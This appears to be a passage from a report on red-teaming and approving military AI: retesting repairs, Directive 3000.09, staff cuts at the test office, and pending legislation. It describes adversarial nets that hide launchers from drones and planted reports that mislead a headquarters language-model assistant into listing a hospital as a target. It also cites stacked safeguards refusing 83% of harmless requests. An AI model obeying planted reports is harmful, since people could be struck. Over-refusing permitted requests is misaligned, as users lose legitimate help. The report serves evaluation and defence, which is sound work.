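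Repeating the old attacks can't show that engineers fixed the underlying flaw. To test that, the army needs new attackers who know what the engineers changed and have as much time and money as the first team. When Tseng and colleagues retrained attackers against repaired Go programs, the attackers won again. New people also help because the first team may keep trying the idea that worked before.

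Finally, testers measure what the repair cost in ordinary use. The results for the drone might look like this.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original net hides the launcher | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Roof patch hides the launcher | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fresh attackers' best net hides the launcher | – | 12 of 20 |
| Drone finds a launcher with no net | 90% | 86% |

The repair stopped the original net but not the general method. The fall from 18 to 12 might not be a real improvement, because a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two nets were equally good.

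The value of the repair depends on how often the enemy uses nets. The drone used to find 10% of launchers under the best known net and now finds 40%, but its detection rate for launchers without nets has fallen by 4 percentage points. The repaired drone therefore finds more launchers overall if more than about 12% of them are under such nets.

Testers would need about 1,000 launcher sightings for each version to reliably detect a loss of 4 points. They would need fewer if they ran both versions on the same recorded video, because differences in weather and terrain would cancel out.

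Testers should also measure losses on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests. The combined safeguards refused 83%.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends tracking each flaw found until someone has repaired it and checked that the repair caused no new problem. For the drone, the testers now add the fresh attackers' net to the list of old attacks, and they will need another set of fresh attackers to test the next repair.

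### Preventing attacks or replacing software quickly

An army can try to make attacks fail, or it can accept that some will succeed and focus on detecting them and replacing the software. Slides from the Pentagon's test office, published by SERC (2024), favour speed, predicting that the advantage in future wars will go to the side that can improve its software "most rapidly & reliably".

If the enemy makes n attempts a day, each succeeds with probability s, and the army takes T days to notice the attack and replace the software, about n × s × T attempts will succeed. For example, if the enemy tries to get five launchers through each day, with a 60% success rate and a ten-day delay before the software is replaced, 30 launchers get through. Halving the success rate reduces that to 15, shortening the delay to four days reduces it to 12, and doing both reduces it to 6.

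The calculation assumes that the enemy has no new attack ready when the update arrives and that the army notices the current one, which is difficult when a successful attack leaves an empty screen. The army can look for missed targets by comparing rocket launch sites with the drone's recorded video. Testers can measure the delay directly by having the red team introduce a new net without warning, then timing how long it takes for someone to notice and how long it takes for every drone to get the update.

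DoD also wants fielded systems to be able to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. That is faster than writing a repair, but the earlier version still has its old weaknesses. An enemy who knows this could attack the new version to make the army bring back one that the enemy can already beat. Testers should therefore run each new attack against every version the army keeps in reserve.

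Updating the AI quickly can't undo an opponent's first success. If the battalion hides one launcher, the army can still find the next one after an update. But if the battalion tricks the headquarters assistant into listing a hospital as a target and the army fires, an update an hour later is too late to prevent the strike.

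## Deciding whether the tested system may be fielded

Somebody has to decide whether a system's test results are good enough before it enters service, because an update can't undo a mistaken strike. In the United States, who decides depends on whether the system is a weapon and how much it does on its own.

### The American rule on adaptive adversaries

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon with autonomous functions works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". On a plain reading, a stored list of attacks doesn't meet that requirement, because a list can't adapt.

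Paul Scharre (2023) of the think tank CNAS points out that this version of the directive replaces "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", and calls this a softer requirement. The directive's section on testing still uses "ensure", so the change may matter less than it seems, and neither phrase sets a threshold for passing.

The officials reviewing a weapon could set a threshold themselves. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the enemy's best net hides a launcher from an armed drone no more than 10% of the time. The drone would have to find the launcher in 29 out of 29 attempts, because if the net hid it 10% of the time, the chance of that result would be just under 5% (0.9^29). Even then, the result would apply only to the net used in the trial.

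An autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated, normally needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Several kinds of system don't need this senior review.

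| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review before fielding? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that chooses its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Attack drone that dives on a target an operator chose | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Yes | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No |
| Language model that summarises reports | No | No |

If the army in the example were American, the directive would therefore not cover the reconnaissance drone or the headquarters assistant, even though the army's artillery may fire on what they report. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

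Before fielding, the reviewers must also confirm that lawyers have examined the weapon, that someone will monitor it in use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. If the enemy changes tactics but the weapon stays the same, the directive relies on monitoring to show when it needs more testing. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

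These rules may soon change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum issued on June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, or by September 3, and a review every year after that. On August 13, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version. The department does not appear to have published a revision since, but an official should check before relying on the old text.

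### What the National Academies expected from testing

The National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing in 2023 didn't think testing could provide all the confidence an official needs. It expected testers to check defences against threats a red team had already found, to the extent those threats can be detected. But testers can't try every possible break-in, so the Air Force would have to depend on network security to keep enemies away from training data and stop them from querying a model freely. An official therefore needs evidence about that security as well as the red team's report.

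The committee also expected attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s, before defenders developed broader remedies and common policies. Even an accurate test report may therefore be a poor basis for a fielding decision two years later.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the directive's standards. In the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), the acting director called for sustained investment in test ranges and equipment that can imitate enemy systems using AI. The acting director also asked testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and said staff would need deep, up-to-date technical expertise.

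The office also wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing so that weapons reach troops sooner. This should catch some flaws while they are cheap to fix, but testers would still need to hold some attackers back until the end of testing.

The office has far fewer people for this work than in early 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and ended contractor support within seven days. By September it had 45 posts. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

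The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list because testing had finished or the programme had ended, so not all of the drop is lost oversight. But the remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Such a team would find it hard to assess an enemy that combines jamming with attacks on AI. According to GAO (2026), stopping work on one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

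The audit identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. Some of the shortage could be temporary, since the office was still analysing its workload in June. However, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for the office's budget to be cut by two-thirds.

The office has removed its public reports from its website, and readers now need a department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for new reports but less convincing for those that had been public for years, because an adversary could already have copied them.

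A second GAO review, published on October 14, 2026, looked at 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. But an official who doesn't know who will monitor a system can't safely approve it assuming that somebody will notice new attacks.

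### The 2026 strategy

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon published an AI strategy in January 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements, including those on testing, that come from Pentagon policy rather than Acts of Congress. Directive 3000.09 is one such policy, so the board could perhaps waive its testing rules too. It is not publicly known whether the board has done so.

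The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. The red team in the drone example spent 60 engineer-days on its attacks. Three engineers could put the same effort into a new language model in the month's 20 or so working days, but they would have no time left to test a repair. The automated evaluation system that the Defense Innovation Unit requested could save some of that time if it adapts its attacks to each model.

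Kane and Chaudhry support much of the effort to remove old barriers, but they argue that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. NSPM-11 made assurance, meaning that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars but didn't name an office to provide it or fund the work. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading projects.

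### What Congress may require

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the directive's testing requirement into law, so that a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements couldn't waive it. The committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, would make the test office responsible for ensuring that covered systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries, though the office has lost most of its staff. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses.

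According to Liang, the House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves more of the detail to the department.

Another provision could make testing less independent. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. The command's testers would understand these systems well, but they would work for the commander who wants to use them.

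None of these provisions was law by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate bill had stalled on July 14, when a motion to move towards debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain because control of both chambers is about to change.

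AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a section of a defence bill that sets rules for notifying people outside the department when it waives the directive.

In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill aimed at companies that supply AI. Its main duties would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

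| What the company would report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| National security incidents, such as theft of a model's parameters | 72 hours after discovery |
| Serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model | 7 days after finding that the problem is material |
| Confirmation that its earlier information is still accurate | At least every 90 days |

The bill is still a proposal, and the secretary would have 180 days after it passed to write the regulations. It would help testers learn when a threat model is out of date. For example, if someone steals a model's parameters, a test that assumed the enemy had only black-box access is no longer realistic.

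### The case for speed and the case for testing

Hegseth made the case for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait for a drone have to scout the road themselves, and some of them may die doing it. A test range also can't reproduce everything a real enemy will try. Brave1 describes Russian crews changing their camouflage and Ukrainian engineers responding, which suggests how much an army can learn by fighting.

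Those who want more testing reply that the enemy also learns from fighting and may save its best attack for an offensive, when it could exploit the same flaw in every drone running the same software. If operators also stop trusting the system, as Kane and Chaudhry warn, fielding it early gains very little.

Both sides are weighing the losses from delaying a system against the losses from fielding a flawed one. Suppose the drone would prevent one casualty a day and a test would delay it by three weeks, which would mean 21 more casualties. Suppose also that the test might find a flaw that would otherwise cause 100 casualties before anybody repaired it. If p is the chance that the test finds such a flaw and engineers can fix it during the delay, testing prevents 100 × p casualties on average, so the delay is worthwhile if p is above 21%. Red teams find flaws more often than that in many of the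 studies described earlier. Much less is known about how many of those flaws an enemy would find, or how much harm they would do in a war.

An official can approve a system with limits instead of releasing it fully or delaying it. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a Pentagon memorandum that takes this approach to counter-drone systems. The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, and it allows interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing supports a judgment that the risk is low or manageable.

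The same memorandum requires a written reason for every refusal. The published summary mentions no such requirement for approvals. If there is none, a busy official has a small incentive to approve. An army that copies the rule should require written reasons for both decisions.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry's work, not only weapons, so it would apply to an AI assistant in a British headquarters. This wider coverage is a significant advantage over the American directive, because a false summary can lead to a strike even when no autonomous weapon is involved. But it doesn't determine how hard the red team must try, and a British official would still need to see the threat model.

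NATO's principles for responsible AI call for testing throughout a system's life, using NATO or national certification procedures. In 2024 the alliance said it wanted a shared network for testing AI. Sharing successful attacks would help most, since an ally that buys the same drone could start its own tests with the nets that have already beaten it. But sharing would also give more people access to information an enemy would like to steal.

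Much less is public about China. CSET researchers who studied Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 found orders for AI to use in information and electronic warfare. The orders show an interest in disrupting an opponent's sensors and networks, but they don't show how well Chinese forces can attack a particular model, so an official shouldn't assume that the model is safe from them.

### Five possible decisions

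The official who receives a test report can approve the system, limit it, change it, send it back or reject it. Each decision fits a different kind of result.

| Decision | Test result that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Fresh attackers with at least the enemy's resources rarely succeed against the exact version that troops will use | The drone finds the launcher in 29 of 29 attempts against the best net |
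| Restrict use | Attacks succeed only in conditions that commanders can avoid, or cause harm only when people rely on the system in a particular way | Decoys fool the drone at dusk but rarely at noon, so it flies at noon |
| Add safeguards | The model fails, but the whole system withstands new attacks once it has an extra check | A second detector catches most of the launchers that the first one misses |
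| Retest | The result doesn't apply to the system or the enemy in question | The supplier replaced the model after the trial |
| Refuse | A cheap attack causes grave harm, and no restriction or safeguard stopped it in testing | Planted reports still make the assistant list a hospital as a target |

The decision must take into account the army's alternatives and how it will use the drone, as well as the attack success rate. New attackers hid the launcher from the repaired drone in 12 of 20 attempts, a poor result for the drone. But the army may have no better way to watch the road, and a drone that finds some launchers is more useful than none, provided nobody treats an empty screen as proof that the road is clear. The official could therefore approve the drone for finding targets and forbid commanders from using it alone to declare a route safe.

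If planted reports put a hospital on the target list in 12 of 20 attempts, that rate would justify barring the assistant from proposing any targets. The army might still use it to sort supply records, after testing it separately for that job.

Restrictions and safeguards also need testing. Officers in a hurry may treat an empty screen as a sign that the road is safe, even when a rule tells them not to. Testers should show officers an empty screen in an exercise and see whether they send a convoy down the road. If many do, the rule isn't being followed, and the official should require confirmation from a second source before any convoy moves.

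A limited approval should also say when it ends. For the drone, the official might allow 90 days, or less if the supplier changes the software or the enemy captures a newer model. The battalion can revise its net in a week, so the red team should keep testing new nets during that period. The official should name someone with the authority to ground the drones if one of the new nets works.
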